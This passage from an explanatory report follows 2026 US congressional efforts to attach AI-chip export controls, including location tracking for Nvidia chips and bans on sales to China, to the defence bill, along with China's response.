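Huizenga's amendment was filed in June, but members could offer only the amendments to the defence bill that the House Rules Committee had listed in its report. The House passed the bill on 22 July (Bullis, 2026, *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*). It is unclear whether the bill it passed included Huizenga's text.

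The Senate had taken up the measure separately. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported on 15 July that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the plan as a disruption of global supply chains. His quoted remarks concerned trade and politics and did not repeat the allegation about backdoors.

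The bill was still under negotiation on 3 December, when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three measures to the defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. At a hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

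Faisal describes the agreed measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the range of mechanisms in the June amendment. As of his report on 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the repair allowance and the kill-switch clause were still draft wording.
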